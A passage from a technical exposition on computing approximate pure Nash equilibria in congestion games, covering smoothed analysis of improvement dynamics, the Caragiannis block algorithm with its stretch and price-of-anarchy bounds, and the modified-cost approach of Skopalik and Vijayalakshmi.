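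In 2011, Caragiannis and colleagues conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm can find (1 + ε)-approximate equilibria for every small ε, even with linear costs. A proof would need a new way to make small savings affect players' choices, because a linear cost with a nonnegative constant term cannot be negligible for one user and dominant for two. Scheder and Tantow suggest starting from their ordered clause problem.

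## A scheme that works when costs are randomly perturbed

The hardness results for general congestion games depend on very precisely tuned costs. With 100 clauses and α = 2, Scheder and Tantow's game needs both a cost of 1 and a cost of 3^99. Real costs, such as travel times, come from measurements and estimates that are never accurate to 48 digits. Smoothed analysis accounts for this by measuring how long an algorithm takes after small random errors are added to a worst-case input. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice although it can take exponential time in the worst case.

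Giannakopoulos proved that under smoothed analysis every congestion game has an FPTAS. The algorithm is the plain improvement procedure.

### The noise model

An adversary first fixes the players, the resources and the strategies. For every resource r and load k, it then chooses any probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 whose density never exceeds φ, and the cost c_r(k) is drawn independently from this distribution. A cost therefore lands in any given interval of length x with probability at most φx.

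If φ = 1, every cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which is the average case. If φ = 10, the adversary can confine a cost to an interval of width 0.1, for example between 0.5 and 0.6. If φ = 2^50, the adversary can fix about the first 50 binary digits of a cost. The model approaches the worst case as φ grows. *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes an equivalent form, in which the adversary picks exact values, random noise is added to each, and φ is the highest density of the noise.

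The running time is the expected number of moves for the adversary's worst choice of game and distributions. Random real numbers have infinitely many digits, so a computer could not read them in full. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos, 2024) sets this problem aside by counting moves and assuming exact arithmetic on real numbers.

### The expected number of moves

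The expected length of the longest sequence of (1+ε)-moves, taken over all starting states, is at most polynomial in φ, 1/ε, n and m.

The proof combines the two earlier bounds on the number of moves, one based on the cost ratio and the other on the number of load profiles. Let T be the length of the longest sequence. Since no cost exceeds 1,

T ≤ A / c_min, where A = (1 + 1/ε) · n · m, and T ≤ L, where L = (n+1)^m.

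Neither bound is enough alone, because L is exponential in m and the expected value of 1/c_min can be infinite. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected value of 1/X is the integral of 1/x from 0 to 1, which is infinite. Very small values of X are rare, but they make 1/X large enough for the average to diverge.

Capping 1/X at some M solves the problem, even if M is very large. For a uniform X, the expected value of the smaller of 1/X and M is 1 + ln M, which is only about 36 for M = 2^50 and 231 for M = 10^100.

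The same holds for any random X that falls below x with probability at most qx, for every x > 0. If M ≥ q, the expected value of min(1/X, M) is at most

q · (1 + ln(M/q)).

The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a nonnegative quantity is the area under the curve that plots the probability of exceeding t against t. For t up to q, this probability is at most 1, so the area is at most q. For t between q and M, 1/X exceeds t only if X is below 1/t, which has probability at most q/t, so the area is at most q · ln(M/q). Beyond M the area is zero because of the cap.

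The game has n · m costs, and each falls below x with probability at most φx. The smallest falls below x with probability at most nmφx, so the lemma applies to c_min with q = nmφ. Since T is at most A · min(1/c_min, L/A), the expected value of T is at most

A · q · (1 + ln(L/(A·q))) ≤ (1 + 1/ε) · φ · n² · m² · (1 + m · ln(n+1)).

If L is smaller than A · q, the final bound still holds because T never exceeds L. The number of load profiles is exponential, but the bound now depends only on its logarithm, which contributes a factor of about m · ln(n+1).

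In the running example with 10 players, 20 resources and ε = 0.1, and with φ = 10, A is 2,200 and q is 2,000, so the expected number of moves is at most about 1.5 · 10^8. Counting the 11^20 load profiles gives a much weaker bound of 6.7 · 10^20. With probability at least 99 per cent, every cost is above 5 · 10^−6, and then no sequence from any starting state exceeds 4.4 · 10^8 moves.

The bound does not depend on the number of strategies, so the theorem covers network games with exponentially many paths, where a shortest-path computation finds each move.

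### Noise that respects the form of the costs

Adding independent noise to every c_r(k) can produce costs that fall as load rises. Suppose a road costs 0.50 for one driver and 0.52 for two, and each value is increased by an independent random amount, uniform between 0 and 0.1. In about a third of cases, the road then costs less for two drivers than for one. The theorem still holds, since neither bound on T requires costs to rise with load, but the game is no longer a sensible model of traffic.

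Giannakopoulos and colleagues avoid this by applying the noise to the parameters that define the cost function:

- In a step-function game, the cost of a resource rises by a jump at each of at most d loads. The adversary fixes these loads exactly, and the noise affects only the sizes of the jumps. The jumps are never negative, so the cost never falls with load.
- In a polynomial game, the noise affects the coefficients of the polynomials. These also remain nonnegative.

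With n jumps per resource, a step function can represent any cost that never falls with load.

Giannakopoulos's theorem also covers fair cost-sharing games, where each of the k users of a resource r pays an equal share a_r/k of its fixed price a_r. Here the noise affects only the prices, and the users still split them equally.

The proof barely changes in these models. In a step-function game, a player who can lower its cost has a positive cost, which includes at least the first jump of some resource. So only m random values, rather than n · m, can make the player's cost very small. The same is true in a polynomial game, where a resource's cost is at least any one of its coefficients, and in a cost-sharing game, where it is at least a_r/n. The largest potential is at most nmd with step functions, m(d+1)n^(d+1) with polynomials of degree d, and m · (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) with cost sharing.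 The table gives the resulting bounds without constant factors, and their values with all constants for the running example.

| Cost model | What the noise affects | Expected moves, up to a constant | n = 10, m = 20, ε = 0.1, φ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | each c_r(k) | φ · n² · m³ · ln n / ε | 1.5 · 10^8 |
| Step functions | size of each jump | φ · d · n · m³ · ln n / ε | 4.6 · 10^7 (d = 3) |
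| Polynomials | each coefficient | φ · (d+1) · n^(d+1) · m³ · ln n / ε | 2.9 · 10^8 (d = 1) |
| Cost sharing | each price | φ · n · m³ · (ln n)² / ε | 4.5 · 10^7 |

For polynomial costs, the bound is polynomial only if the degree is fixed. In the example, it is already about 4.9 · 10^10 with cubic costs.

### What the noise does to hard games

In Scheder and Tantow's game with α = 2, clause j costs 3^j when it fails. Divided by the largest cost, clause 99 costs 1, clause 98 costs 0.33, clause 97 costs 0.11 and clause 96 costs 0.04. Noise of width 0.1 is therefore larger than the costs of 97 of the 100 clauses, and the order of those costs no longer determines which moves are improvements. Noise that preserves the whole order would need a width of about 3^−99, so φ would be about 10^47 and the bound on the number of moves would be too large to be useful.

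The bound cannot be strengthened to one that depends only on the number of digits of φ. An α-move saves strictly more than the required factor, so it remains an α-move under a small enough change in the costs. The exponentially long sequences in worst-case games are therefore still possible under very small noise, and a φ with polynomially many digits is large enough to allow noise that small.

The result also depends on noise whose size is fixed relative to the largest cost. Measurement errors are often proportional to the quantity measured, and proportional errors don't remove the hardness. Suppose every cost may be up to 10 per cent higher than intended, and let clause j have an intended cost of b^j, with b = 1 + 1.1α. As before, an improving flip whose heaviest affected clause is j takes the player's cost from at least b^j to at most

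1.1 · (1 + b + ... + b^(j−1)) < 1.1 · b^j / (b − 1) = b^j / α.

The flip is still an α-move regardless of the errors, so every α-approximate equilibrium still solves the clause problem. For α = 2, replacing the powers of 3 with powers of 3.2 is enough. The smoothed model excludes this case because a cost of 3.2^−99 with an error of 10 per cent has an extremely high probability density.

Fixed-size noise speeds up the search mainly by raising small costs, much like the constants that Chien and Sinclair added to the clause game, and the same caveat applies. If the noise adds between 0 and w to every cost, a (1+ε)-approximate equilibrium s of the perturbed game satisfies

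C_i(s) ≤ (1+ε) · (C_i(s') + m · w)

for every switch by player i in the original game. As with rounding to a fixed unit, a multiplicative guarantee for every player requires w to be at most ε · c_min/m. Then φ is at least m/(ε · c_min), and the bound on the number of moves again grows with the cost ratio.

Adding noise on purpose is a poor way to solve a particular game. With w = 0.0001 in the running example, the expected number of moves is at most about 1.2 · 10^11, and the result has a multiplicative error as well as an additive error of 0.0022. Under Roth's rule, players who ignore savings below 0.0022 need at most about 91,000 moves and have no multiplicative error. The theorem is more useful for explaining why players' own moves may settle quickly in games whose costs already contain random errors. It gives no guarantee for any particular game, because the average number of moves can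 be polynomial even if a few cases are very slow.

### Exact equilibria under noise

Giannakopoulos and colleagues had already studied exact equilibria, in work first posted in 2022 that introduced these noise models for congestion games. Their result requires that a switch by one player never changes more than B resources, counting both those the player leaves and those it joins. If each player has at most k strategies, any sequence of improving moves reaches an exact equilibrium after an expected number of at most

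3 · n^B · nk(k−1) · (nm)² · φ

moves in the general model.

An approximate equilibrium is easy to reach once no cost is tiny, but the argument for exact equilibria also requires that no saving is tiny. A saving is the difference between two sums of costs, and there can be exponentially many such differences. If a switch changes B resources, each can have n different loads, so the saving can take n^B forms. For each form, with all the costs but one fixed, the saving lies between 0 and δ only if the remaining cost lands in a particular interval of length δ, which has probability at most φδ. There are at most nk(k−1) switches, so some saving lies between 0 and δ with probability at most nk(k−1) · n^B · φδ. Capping the reciprocal of the smallest saving then gives the bound, as it did for the smallest cost.

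Suppose each of the 10 players chooses among 1,000 strategies of three resources each, so that a switch changes at most six of the 20 resources. With φ = 10, the bound is 1.2 · 10^19 moves for exact equilibria and 1.5 · 10^8 for an approximation factor of 1.1. The exact bound grows tenfold with each additional resource that a switch can change. In step-function games with d jumps per resource, (d+1)^B replaces n^B because most changes in load don't cross a jump. If the number of jumps is constant, the bound remains polynomial even when B grows logarithmically with the input size.

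Even when B is a constant, finding an exact equilibrium without noise is PLS-complete. In network games, Giannakopoulos and colleagues require each player to have at most polynomially many paths that can ever be a best response, all of constant length. The theorem on approximate equilibria does not need this condition.

Most research on exact equilibria under noise concerns cut games. In a cut game, each player is a vertex of a weighted graph and chooses one of two sides. It earns the total weight of its edges to players on the other side. The potential is the total weight of the edges between the two sides, so an equilibrium is a cut that no single vertex can improve by switching sides. The weights usually lie between −1 and 1, and φ = 1/2 is the average case.

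When a player with many neighbours moves, its gain depends on which side each of them is on, and there are too many possible arrangements to rule out a tiny gain in all of them. Michael Etscheid and Heiko Röglin therefore considered pairs of consecutive moves by the same player. The total gain of a pair depends only on the neighbours that moved an odd number of times between the two moves, because the contributions of the others cancel. They showed that a long sequence contains many such pairs whose total gains are linearly independent combinations of the weights, so it is very unlikely that all these gains are tiny. Their bound of φ · n^O(log n) moves is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows slowly with n. Chen and colleagues reduced the exponent to O(√(log n)) by also considering sequences with some moves deleted.

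For some graphs, the bound is polynomial. Angel, Peres and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Local Max-Cut in Smoothed Polynomial Time* for the case where every pair of players has a randomly perturbed weight, and later work by others lowered the bound to about φ · n^7.83. Schwartzman (2023) proved a polynomial bound for sparse graphs in *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs*. It holds if the arboricity, the smallest number of forests into which the edges can be divided, is at most (log n)^(1−δ) for some constant δ > 0. Planar graphs, for example, have arboricity at most 3. He called the question of whether a polynomial bound holds for arbitrary graphs a major open problem.

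*Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta, 2018) extends these methods to games where each player has a constant number of strategies and plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, in which both receive the same payoff. With noise on all payoffs, the players reach an exact equilibrium after an expected polynomial number of moves if all players are neighbours, and after an expected quasi-polynomial number on arbitrary graphs.

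Random noise does not always make local search fast. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (Michel and Scott, 2023) studies a search in which each step may move up to three vertices if this increases the total weight of the cut. On some graphs with Θ(n) vertices, the search can take 2^Ω(√n) steps even if every weight is uniformly random. Some of these steps move three vertices when moving just one of them would have increased the cut more, so a search that always makes the best available move might still be fast.

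They also built a family of cut games without noise in which the players have only one improving move at each step. One of these games has 244 vertices and takes about 1.2 · 10^15 single-vertex moves to reach equilibrium. Its weights range in size from 1 to about 2 · 10^28, and such a wide range is typical of the worst cases that noise removes.

Games without a potential can remain hard after perturbation. As Boodaghians and colleagues note, no algorithm finds a mixed equilibrium of a general two-player game in smoothed polynomial time unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. This is because even an additive approximation is hard to find in these games when the tolerance shrinks polynomially with the size of the game.

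## A constant-factor algorithm for linear and polynomial costs

In asymmetric games, players with tiny costs may keep making α-moves for exponentially many steps while the potential barely changes. The 2011 algorithm of Caragiannis and colleagues therefore lets the players with the highest costs settle first, fixes their strategies, and then works down to players with lower costs.

If all costs are linear with nonnegative coefficients, the algorithm finds a (2+ε)-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in n, m and 1/ε. If the costs are polynomials of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, the factor is d^O(d), which is a constant for any fixed d. No earlier polynomial-time algorithm had achieved a constant factor for such a broad class of asymmetric congestion games.

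### Solo costs

To decide who settles first, the algorithm needs to know roughly how much each player will pay. It uses the player's solo cost, which is the lowest cost the player could have if nobody else took part:

σ_i = the minimum of Σ c_r(1) over all strategies of player i.

The strategy that achieves this minimum is the player's solo strategy. Costs never fall with load, so player i's cost is always at least σ_i. A polynomial of degree d with nonnegative coefficients satisfies c_r(k) ≤ k^d · c_r(1), so the solo strategy costs at most n^d · σ_i, even if all the other players use the same resources. Immediately after a best response, player i's cost is therefore between σ_i and n^d · σ_i. With 100 players and linear costs, a player whose solo cost is 2 has a cost between 2 and 200 after any best response.

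Players with low solo costs can therefore raise the others' costs only by a limited amount. When a player joins some resources, it raises the cost of anyone else using them by at most its own cost there. So the player in the example can add at most 200 to another player's cost by making a best response, which hardly matters to a player whose cost is a billion.

### Blocks and phases

The algorithm sorts players into blocks by solo cost. The upper boundary of the first block, b_1, is the highest solo cost in the game, and each further boundary is lower by the same factor:

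b_t / b_(t+1) = 2^(d+1) · n^(2ψ+d+1).

Here ψ is a positive constant that the user of the algorithm chooses. Block t contains the players whose solo costs are above b_(t+1) and at most b_t. With n = 100, ψ = 1 and d = 1, the factor is 4 · 100^4, or 400 million. Even if the highest solo cost is 2^50 times the lowest, there are at most three blocks.

The algorithm also uses two thresholds for moves. One is q = 1 + n^(−ψ), which is just above 1. The other, p, depends on the stretch, which is the largest ratio between the potential at a q-approximate equilibrium and the lowest potential of any state. If θ(q) is an upper bound on the stretch, p is given by

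1/p = 1/θ(q) − n^(−ψ),

which makes p slightly larger than θ(q). The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Every player starts on its solo strategy.
2. In phase 1, players in block 1 make p-moves and players in block 2 make q-moves, in any order, until nobody in either block has such a move. Each move is a best response. All other players stay where they are.
3. Block 1 never moves again. In phase 2, players in block 2 make p-moves and players in block 3 make q-moves. The later phases continue in the same way until every block has settled.

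Every block except the first therefore gets two turns. In the first turn, its players move for savings of as little as about 1 per cent, and in the second they move only if doing so cuts their cost by more than a factor of p. For linear costs, θ(q) = 2q/(2 − q). With n = 100 and ψ = 1, q = 1.01, θ(q) ≈ 2.04 and p ≈ 2.08.

For example, suppose the three drivers who choose between road a (cost 2k) and road b (cost 3k) play in a game with 97 other players, who never use these roads. Each driver has a solo cost of 2, so all three start on road a and pay 6 each. If the highest solo cost among the other players is a billion, the second block begins at b_2 = 2.5 and contains the three drivers. In phase 1, one of them moves to road b, which cuts that driver's cost from 6 to 3, and the three reach an exact equilibrium.

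If no player has a solo cost above 2, the drivers are in block 1 and may make only p-moves. Switching to road b would halve a driver's cost, which falls short of the required factor of 2.08, so all three stay on road a. This is a 2-approximate equilibrium, although a single move would have produced an exact one.

### Why there are two thresholds

Solo costs may be spread evenly over a huge range, so wherever the algorithm draws a boundary between groups of players, a player just above it may have almost the same solo cost as a player just below it. The first then has to stay put while the second is still moving. If wide gaps separated the groups, one threshold just above 1 would be enough. Each group in turn could make q-moves until none remained and then stay fixed, because the players in later groups would have too little cost to affect it.

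The harm can be large. Suppose a settled player could switch to a resource that costs k when k players use it, and its only users are nine players from the next block. Switching would give the settled player a cost of 10, but only 1 if all nine leave. The algorithm must therefore ensure that, by the time block t−1 stops moving, the players in block t have little left to gain by moving.

Bringing block t to a q-approximate equilibrium beforehand is necessary but not sufficient, because a small disturbance can still set off a series of moves. Suppose resources a, b, c and d each have cost k when k players use them. Player 1 chooses between {a, b} and {d}, and player 2 between {c, d} and {b}. If both choose their two-resource strategies, each has cost 2 and would still have cost 2 after switching alone, so this is an equilibrium.

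Now a player from the next block joins a, which raises player 1's cost to 3. Its cost on d would be 2, so with a threshold of 1.01 it moves there. This raises player 2's cost to 3 and leaves b empty, so player 2 moves to b, where its cost is 1. A single arrival has made both players move, and c is now empty. With a threshold of 2.08, player 1 would have stayed, because moving would have reduced its cost only by a factor of 1.5.

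In general, a threshold above the stretch rules out such a chain of moves. Suppose first that block t is at a q-approximate equilibrium and that only players in block t then make p-moves. The movers are the players who move at least once. With everyone else fixed, the game among the movers is also a congestion game. A resource with f fixed users costs c_r(f + k) when k movers use it, so linear costs remain linear.

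Let C be a mover's cost just after its last move. Before that move it paid more than p · C, so the move lowered the movers' potential by more than (p − 1) · C. The values of C add up to at least the movers' final potential. To see this, list the movers on a resource in the order in which they made their last moves. The k-th found k − 1 others already there to stay, so it paid at least as much as the k-th term of the potential. All the last moves together therefore lowered the potential by more than p − 1 times its final value, which means that

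final potential < initial potential / p.

But the movers started at a q-approximate equilibrium, so the potential cannot fall below its initial value divided by θ(q). This is a contradiction because p is larger than θ(q), so no player in block t can have moved. The actual phase differs only in that players in block t+1, whose costs are much lower, also move.

### The stretch with linear costs

For linear costs, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the potential of a q-approximate equilibrium is at most 2q/(2 − q) times the minimum when 1 ≤ q < 2. The proof compares only the loads on each resource in a q-approximate equilibrium s and in a state s* with the lowest potential. Suppose resource r costs a_r · k when k players use it, and let x and y be its loads in s and s*.

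In s, no player pays more than q times what it would pay after switching to its strategy in s*, where it would find at most x + 1 users on each resource, including itself. Adding up these inequalities for all players gives

Σ a_r · x² ≤ q · Σ a_r · y(x + 1).

The potential of s is Σ a_r · (x² + x)/2. Doubling it and using the inequality gives

2Φ(s) = Σ a_r · x² + Σ a_r · x ≤ q · Σ a_r · (xy + y + x).

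For any whole numbers x, y ≥ 0,

xy ≤ x²/2 − x/2 + y².

If x is 0 or 1, this reduces to 0 ≤ y² or y ≤ y². If x is at least 2, then x²/2 − x/2 is at least x²/4, so the right side exceeds the left by at least (x/2 − y)². Substituting the inequality for xy gives

2Φ(s) ≤ q · Σ a_r · (x²/2 + x/2 + y² + y) = q · Φ(s) + 2q · Φ(s*),

and solving for Φ(s) gives the bound. Constant terms in the costs do not change the result. The inequality for xy fails for x = 1 and y = 1/2, so the proof depends on the fact that players cannot split themselves between strategies.

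For exact equilibria, where q = 1, the bound is 2. It cannot be lower, because in the game with resources a, b, c and d, the potential is 4 when both players use their two-resource strategies, but 2 when player 1 uses d and player 2 uses b.

### How much block t can still move

A full phase also includes the moves of block t+1, which add an error to the argument about movers. Let

H = n^(d+1) · b_(t+1).

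This is the largest total cost the players in block t+1 could have on their solo strategies. Their total cost just after their last moves cannot exceed it, because each player makes best responses and could always return to its solo strategy. For t ≥ 2, let Φ_M be the potential of the movers from block t at the start of phase t. The bound on Φ_M takes three steps.

1. At the start of the phase, the players in block t+1 are still on their solo strategies. The potential of all movers from both blocks is therefore at most Φ_M + H.
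2. The earlier argument again compares the last moves with the final costs, except that up to H of those final costs now belongs to block t+1. The result is that the final potential of all movers is below Φ_M/p + H.
3. Suppose the movers from block t+1 now returned to their solo strategies. This would raise the potential by at most H. The resulting state would differ from the one at the start only in the strategies of the movers from block t, who began at a q-approximate equilibrium, so its potential must be at least Φ_M/θ(q).

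Together these steps give

Φ_M/θ(q) < Φ_M/p + 2H.

Since p is chosen so that 1/θ(q) − 1/p = n^(−ψ), Φ_M is less than 2n^ψ · H. The potential of all the movers at the start of the phase is therefore less than (2n^ψ + 1) · H.

With 100 players, linear costs and ψ = 1, H is b_t/40,000, so the movers' potential is at most about half a per cent of b_t. The players in block t could incur a total cost of up to 10,000 · b_t, but players who no longer move incur nearly all of it. A player's cost cannot exceed the potential of any group it belongs to, so only players with solo costs below about half a per cent of b_t can still move in phase t. Players in the top part of the block, where solo costs range over a factor of about 200, have already settled.

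### The number of moves

At the start of phase 1, every player is on its solo strategy, so the potential of the players in blocks 1 and 2 is at most n^(d+1) · b_1. After any move, a player in these blocks still pays more than b_3, and before the move it paid more than q times as much. Each move therefore lowers the potential by more than n^(−ψ) · b_3. Dividing the two quantities shows that phase 1 has at most

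2^(2d+2) · n^(5ψ+3d+3)

moves. Later phases start with a much lower potential, and the same calculation gives about 2^(d+2) · n^(4ψ+2d+2) moves for each. At most 2n phases involve any players at all, because each nonempty block takes part in two.

The bound does not depend on the size of the costs or the number of resources or strategies, but the running time does depend on how long it takes to compute a best response.

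The guaranteed factor is p · (1 + 4n^(−ψ)), which allows for the harm that later phases do to settled players. A larger ψ brings this factor closer to 2 but makes the bound on the number of moves much larger, as the table shows for 100 players and linear costs.

| ψ | q | p | Guaranteed factor | Moves in phase 1, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.24 | 4.53 | 1.6 · 10^18 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 2.08 | 2.17 | 1.6 · 10^23 |
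| 1.5 | 1.001 | 2.008 | 2.016 | 1.6 · 10^28 |
| 2 | 1.0001 | 2.0008 | 2.0016 | 1.6 · 10^33 |

For large n^ψ, the guaranteed factor is about 2 + 16/n^ψ. A factor of 2 + ε therefore requires n^ψ to be about 16/ε, and the bound on the number of moves then grows in proportion to n^6/ε^5.

These bounds are polynomial but very large. In a game with 100 players and 100 resources, the plain improvement procedure with a factor of 2.17 has a smaller bound on the number of moves when c_max/c_min is below about 2^63. If the ratio is 2^100, the plain procedure's bound rises to 2.4 · 10^34 moves, while the block algorithm's bound stays the same. Both are worst-case bounds and are probably far above the number of moves a typical game needs.

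### What later phases do to settled players

When block t settles, no player in the block can reduce its cost by more than a factor of p. Later phases can change this by raising a settled player's cost or by lowering the cost of its alternatives.

A settled player's cost rises only if movers join its resources. Each resource whose cost rises for the player has a mover on it at the end of the phase, so its full cost is one of the terms of the movers' potential. The player's total increase is therefore at most the movers' final potential, which is no more than their initial potential.

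The cost of a settled player's alternative falls only if movers leave its resources. Before they left, the movers' potential included the cost of each of these resources at its load then. Adding the settled player as one more user would have raised that cost by at most a factor of 2^d, since costs are polynomials of degree d. The alternative's cost can therefore fall by at most 2^d times the movers' initial potential, which explains the power of 2 in the ratio between block boundaries.

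In the example with 100 players, phase t+1 raises the cost of a player in block t by at most about 0.5 per cent of b_(t+1) and lowers the cost of any alternative by at most about 1 per cent of b_(t+1). Both limits become 400 million times smaller with each subsequent phase, because the boundaries shrink by that factor. Every strategy of a player in block t costs more than b_(t+1), so these changes are small relative to the player's cost and raise the approximation factor from 2.08 to no more than 2.11. The general formula p · (1 + 4n^(−ψ)) gives a looser bound of 2.17.

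### Higher degrees and the price of anarchy

For polynomial costs of degree 2 or more, only the bound on the stretch has to change. Caragiannis and colleagues derive the new bound from the price of anarchy, which compares total costs instead of potentials. For α-approximate equilibria, the price of anarchy is the largest possible ratio between the total cost of such an equilibrium and the lowest total cost of any state of the same game.

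The two ratios are related because the total cost of a state is never far from its potential. Let C(s) be the total cost of state s. Since costs never fall with load, Φ(s) is at most C(s). In the other direction, a resource with cost k^d and load y contributes y^(d+1) to the total cost and 1 + 2^d + ... + y^d to the potential, which is at least y^(d+1)/(d+1). The total cost is therefore at most d+1 times the potential. If s is an α-approximate equilibrium and s* has the lowest potential, then

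Φ(s) ≤ C(s) ≤ PoA(α) · C(s*) ≤ (d+1) · PoA(α) · Φ(s*),

where PoA(α) is the price of anarchy. The stretch is thus at most (d+1) · PoA(α).

Christodoulou and colleagues determined PoA(α) exactly for polynomial costs of every degree. Their proof has the same structure as the bound on the stretch. With linear costs, it uses the inequality

y(x + 1) ≤ x²/3 + 5y²/3,

which holds for all whole numbers x, y ≥ 0. If the total cost of the equilibrium is C and the lowest total cost is C_min, adding up the equilibrium conditions gives C ≤ α · (C/3 + 5C_min/3). For α below 3, this means that C is at most 5α/(3 − α) times C_min.

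This ratio is exact for α up to 4/3. Beyond that, other coefficients in the inequality give a better bound, and from 4/3 to 9/4 the price of anarchy is 11α/(5 − α). For degree d, let w be the smallest positive whole number for which w^(d+1) is at least α(w+1)^d. The price of anarchy is then

α · [w^(2d+1) − (w − 1)(w² − 1)^d] / [w^(d+1) − (w − 1)^(d+1) − α((w+1)^d − w^d)].

Christodoulou and colleagues also constructed games that reach these values. Their construction for linear costs and exact equilibria has three players and six resources, a_1, a_2, a_3, b_1, b_2 and b_3. A resource costs each of its users k when k players use it. Player 1 chooses between {a_1, b_1} and {a_2, a_3, b_2}, player 2 between {a_2, b_2} and {a_3, a_1, b_3}, and player 3 between {a_3, b_3} and {a_1, a_2, b_1}.

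If everyone uses three resources, each player's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A player who switched would have a cost of 3 + 2 = 5, so this is an equilibrium. If everyone uses two resources, each player's cost is 2. The total costs are 15 and 6, a ratio of 2.5. The potentials are 12 and 6, so the game reaches the maximum stretch of 2. The block algorithm would avoid the bad equilibrium, because every player's solo strategy is the one with two resources.

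The table gives the price of anarchy for low degrees and the resulting bound on the stretch at exact equilibria.

| Degree d | PoA, exact equilibria | PoA, α = 2 | Stretch at most, from (d+1) · PoA(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.33 | 5 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 36.7 | 28.8 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 236 | 166 |
| 4 | 268 | 1,650 | 1,338 |

For linear costs, this method gives 5, while the direct proof gives 2. The bounds for higher degrees are probably just as loose. Caragiannis and colleagues used the values for α = 2, which cover every q up to 2 and are enough to show that the factor is d^O(d). For large n^ψ, q is close to 1, so the last column better indicates what the algorithm achieves.

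With quadratic costs, 100 players and ψ = 1, p is about 41, because the term n^(−ψ) = 0.01 is large compared with 1/θ(q) ≈ 0.034. With ψ = 2, p falls to about 29. *Computing Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2012) gives the factor for degree d more precisely as d^(d+o(d)). *Bounding the potential function in congestion games and approximate pure Nash equilibria* (2014) bounds the stretch directly rather than through total cost, which considerably improves the factors for polynomial costs.

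The price of anarchy also limits the total cost of the states that the algorithm finds. With linear costs and an approximation factor close to 2, the total cost is at most about 22/3, or 7.33, times the minimum. With 100 players, the guaranteed factor is 2.17 and the total cost is at most 8.4 times the minimum. The α-moves that Awerbuch and colleagues studied bring the total cost closer to the minimum but need not end at an approximate equilibrium.

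### Where the guarantee stops

The argument about movers needs p to be larger than the stretch, which is 2 for linear costs even at exact equilibria. The algorithm therefore cannot guarantee a factor of 1+ε, however large ψ is. This limit comes from the method of proof and does not rule out a better factor. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi later lowered the factor for linear costs to 1.61 + ε by changing the costs that players respond to when they make q-moves.

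The theorem also covers only sequences that start from the solo strategies and follow the order of the blocks. In phase t, the players in block t+1 have low costs because they have not yet left their solo strategies. From another starting state, their costs could be much higher, and the bound on H would fail.

*Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2011) extended the algorithm to players of different weights. The extended version can start from any state and groups players by their current costs instead of their solo costs. With linear costs, it reaches a factor of (3 + √5)/2 + ε, or about 2.62, after a polynomial number of best responses. The algorithm in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses* (2018) also starts from any state and achieves a factor of d^(d+o(d)) for polynomial costs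 of degree d.

In either version, players cannot reach the result by making selfish moves in any order. Someone has to group them into blocks, decide who may move in each phase, and stop settled players from moving, even when they could still cut their costs by nearly half. A central computer can do this, but drivers choosing their own routes would not. By contrast, Chien and Sinclair's result for symmetric games holds even if an adversary chooses the order, as long as every player gets regular turns.

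The algorithm also requires that the cost of a resource grow by at most a polynomial factor between its first user and its n-th. Bounded jumps do not guarantee this. For example, the cost 2^k only doubles with each additional user, but with 100 players it can rise to 2^99 times its initial value, and a player's solo cost is then almost useless for predicting its cost in the game. The theorem is therefore consistent with *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, which constructs games with bounded jumps where every sequence of α-moves from some state is exponentially long.

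Linear costs with negative constant terms cause the same problem with only two users, because adding the second user can multiply a resource's cost by an arbitrarily large factor. The PLS-completeness result for such costs is therefore also consistent with the theorem.

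## Lowering the factor by changing the costs that players respond to

The block algorithm of Caragiannis and colleagues guarantees a factor slightly above the stretch, which is 2 for linear costs. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi lowered this factor to 1.61 + ε with almost the same algorithm. Each block still gets two turns, but in the first turn players now respond to modified resource costs, chosen so that the state they settle in has a lower true potential. In the second turn they respond to their true costs, so the final guarantee still applies to those costs.

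Changing the costs that players respond to helps in the following game. Resources a, b, c and d each cost k per user when k players use them. Player 1 chooses between {a, b} and {d}, and player 2 between {c, d} and {b}. The equilibrium in which both players choose two resources has a potential of 4, twice the minimum.

Now suppose players respond as if a resource cost 1.61 for one user and 2.22 for two. Player 1 sees a cost of 3.22 on {a, b} and 2.22 on {d}, so it switches. Player 2 now shares d and sees a cost of 3.83, so it moves to b, where it sees 1.61. The potential falls to 2. The modification raises the cost of using a resource alone by 61 per cent, but the cost of sharing it with one other player by only 11 per cent. Players are therefore more willing to switch to a strategy with fewer resources, even if they have to share.

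### The smoothness inequality

Consider a single resource with true cost c(k) and modified cost f(k) when k players use it. Let h(k) = c(1) + ... + c(k), which is the resource's contribution to the true potential Φ at load k. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi look for modified costs and a number λ, as small as possible, such that

λ · h(y) ≥ y · f(x+1) − x · f(x) + h(x) for all loads x, y ≥ 0.

Here x stands for the load in an equilibrium and y for the load in a state with the lowest potential.

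If every resource satisfies this inequality, the potential of any equilibrium under the modified costs is at most λ times the minimum. To see why, let s be such an equilibrium and s* a state of lowest potential. No player in s would see a lower modified cost after switching to its strategy in s*, where it would find at most x + 1 users on each resource, including itself. If the modified costs never fall with load, adding up these conditions for all players gives

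Σ x · f(x) ≤ Σ y · f(x+1), summed over all resources.

Summing the smoothness inequality over all resources gives

λ · Φ(s*) ≥ Σ y · f(x+1) − Σ x · f(x) + Φ(s) ≥ Φ(s).

The name comes from Tim Roughgarden's smoothness framework, which generalizes the standard proofs about the price of anarchy. In those proofs, h is usually the total cost, and players respond to their true costs.

### What true costs alone can achieve

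If players respond to their true costs, then f = c, and the smallest possible λ is the largest value of

[y · c(x+1) − x · c(x) + h(x)] / h(y)

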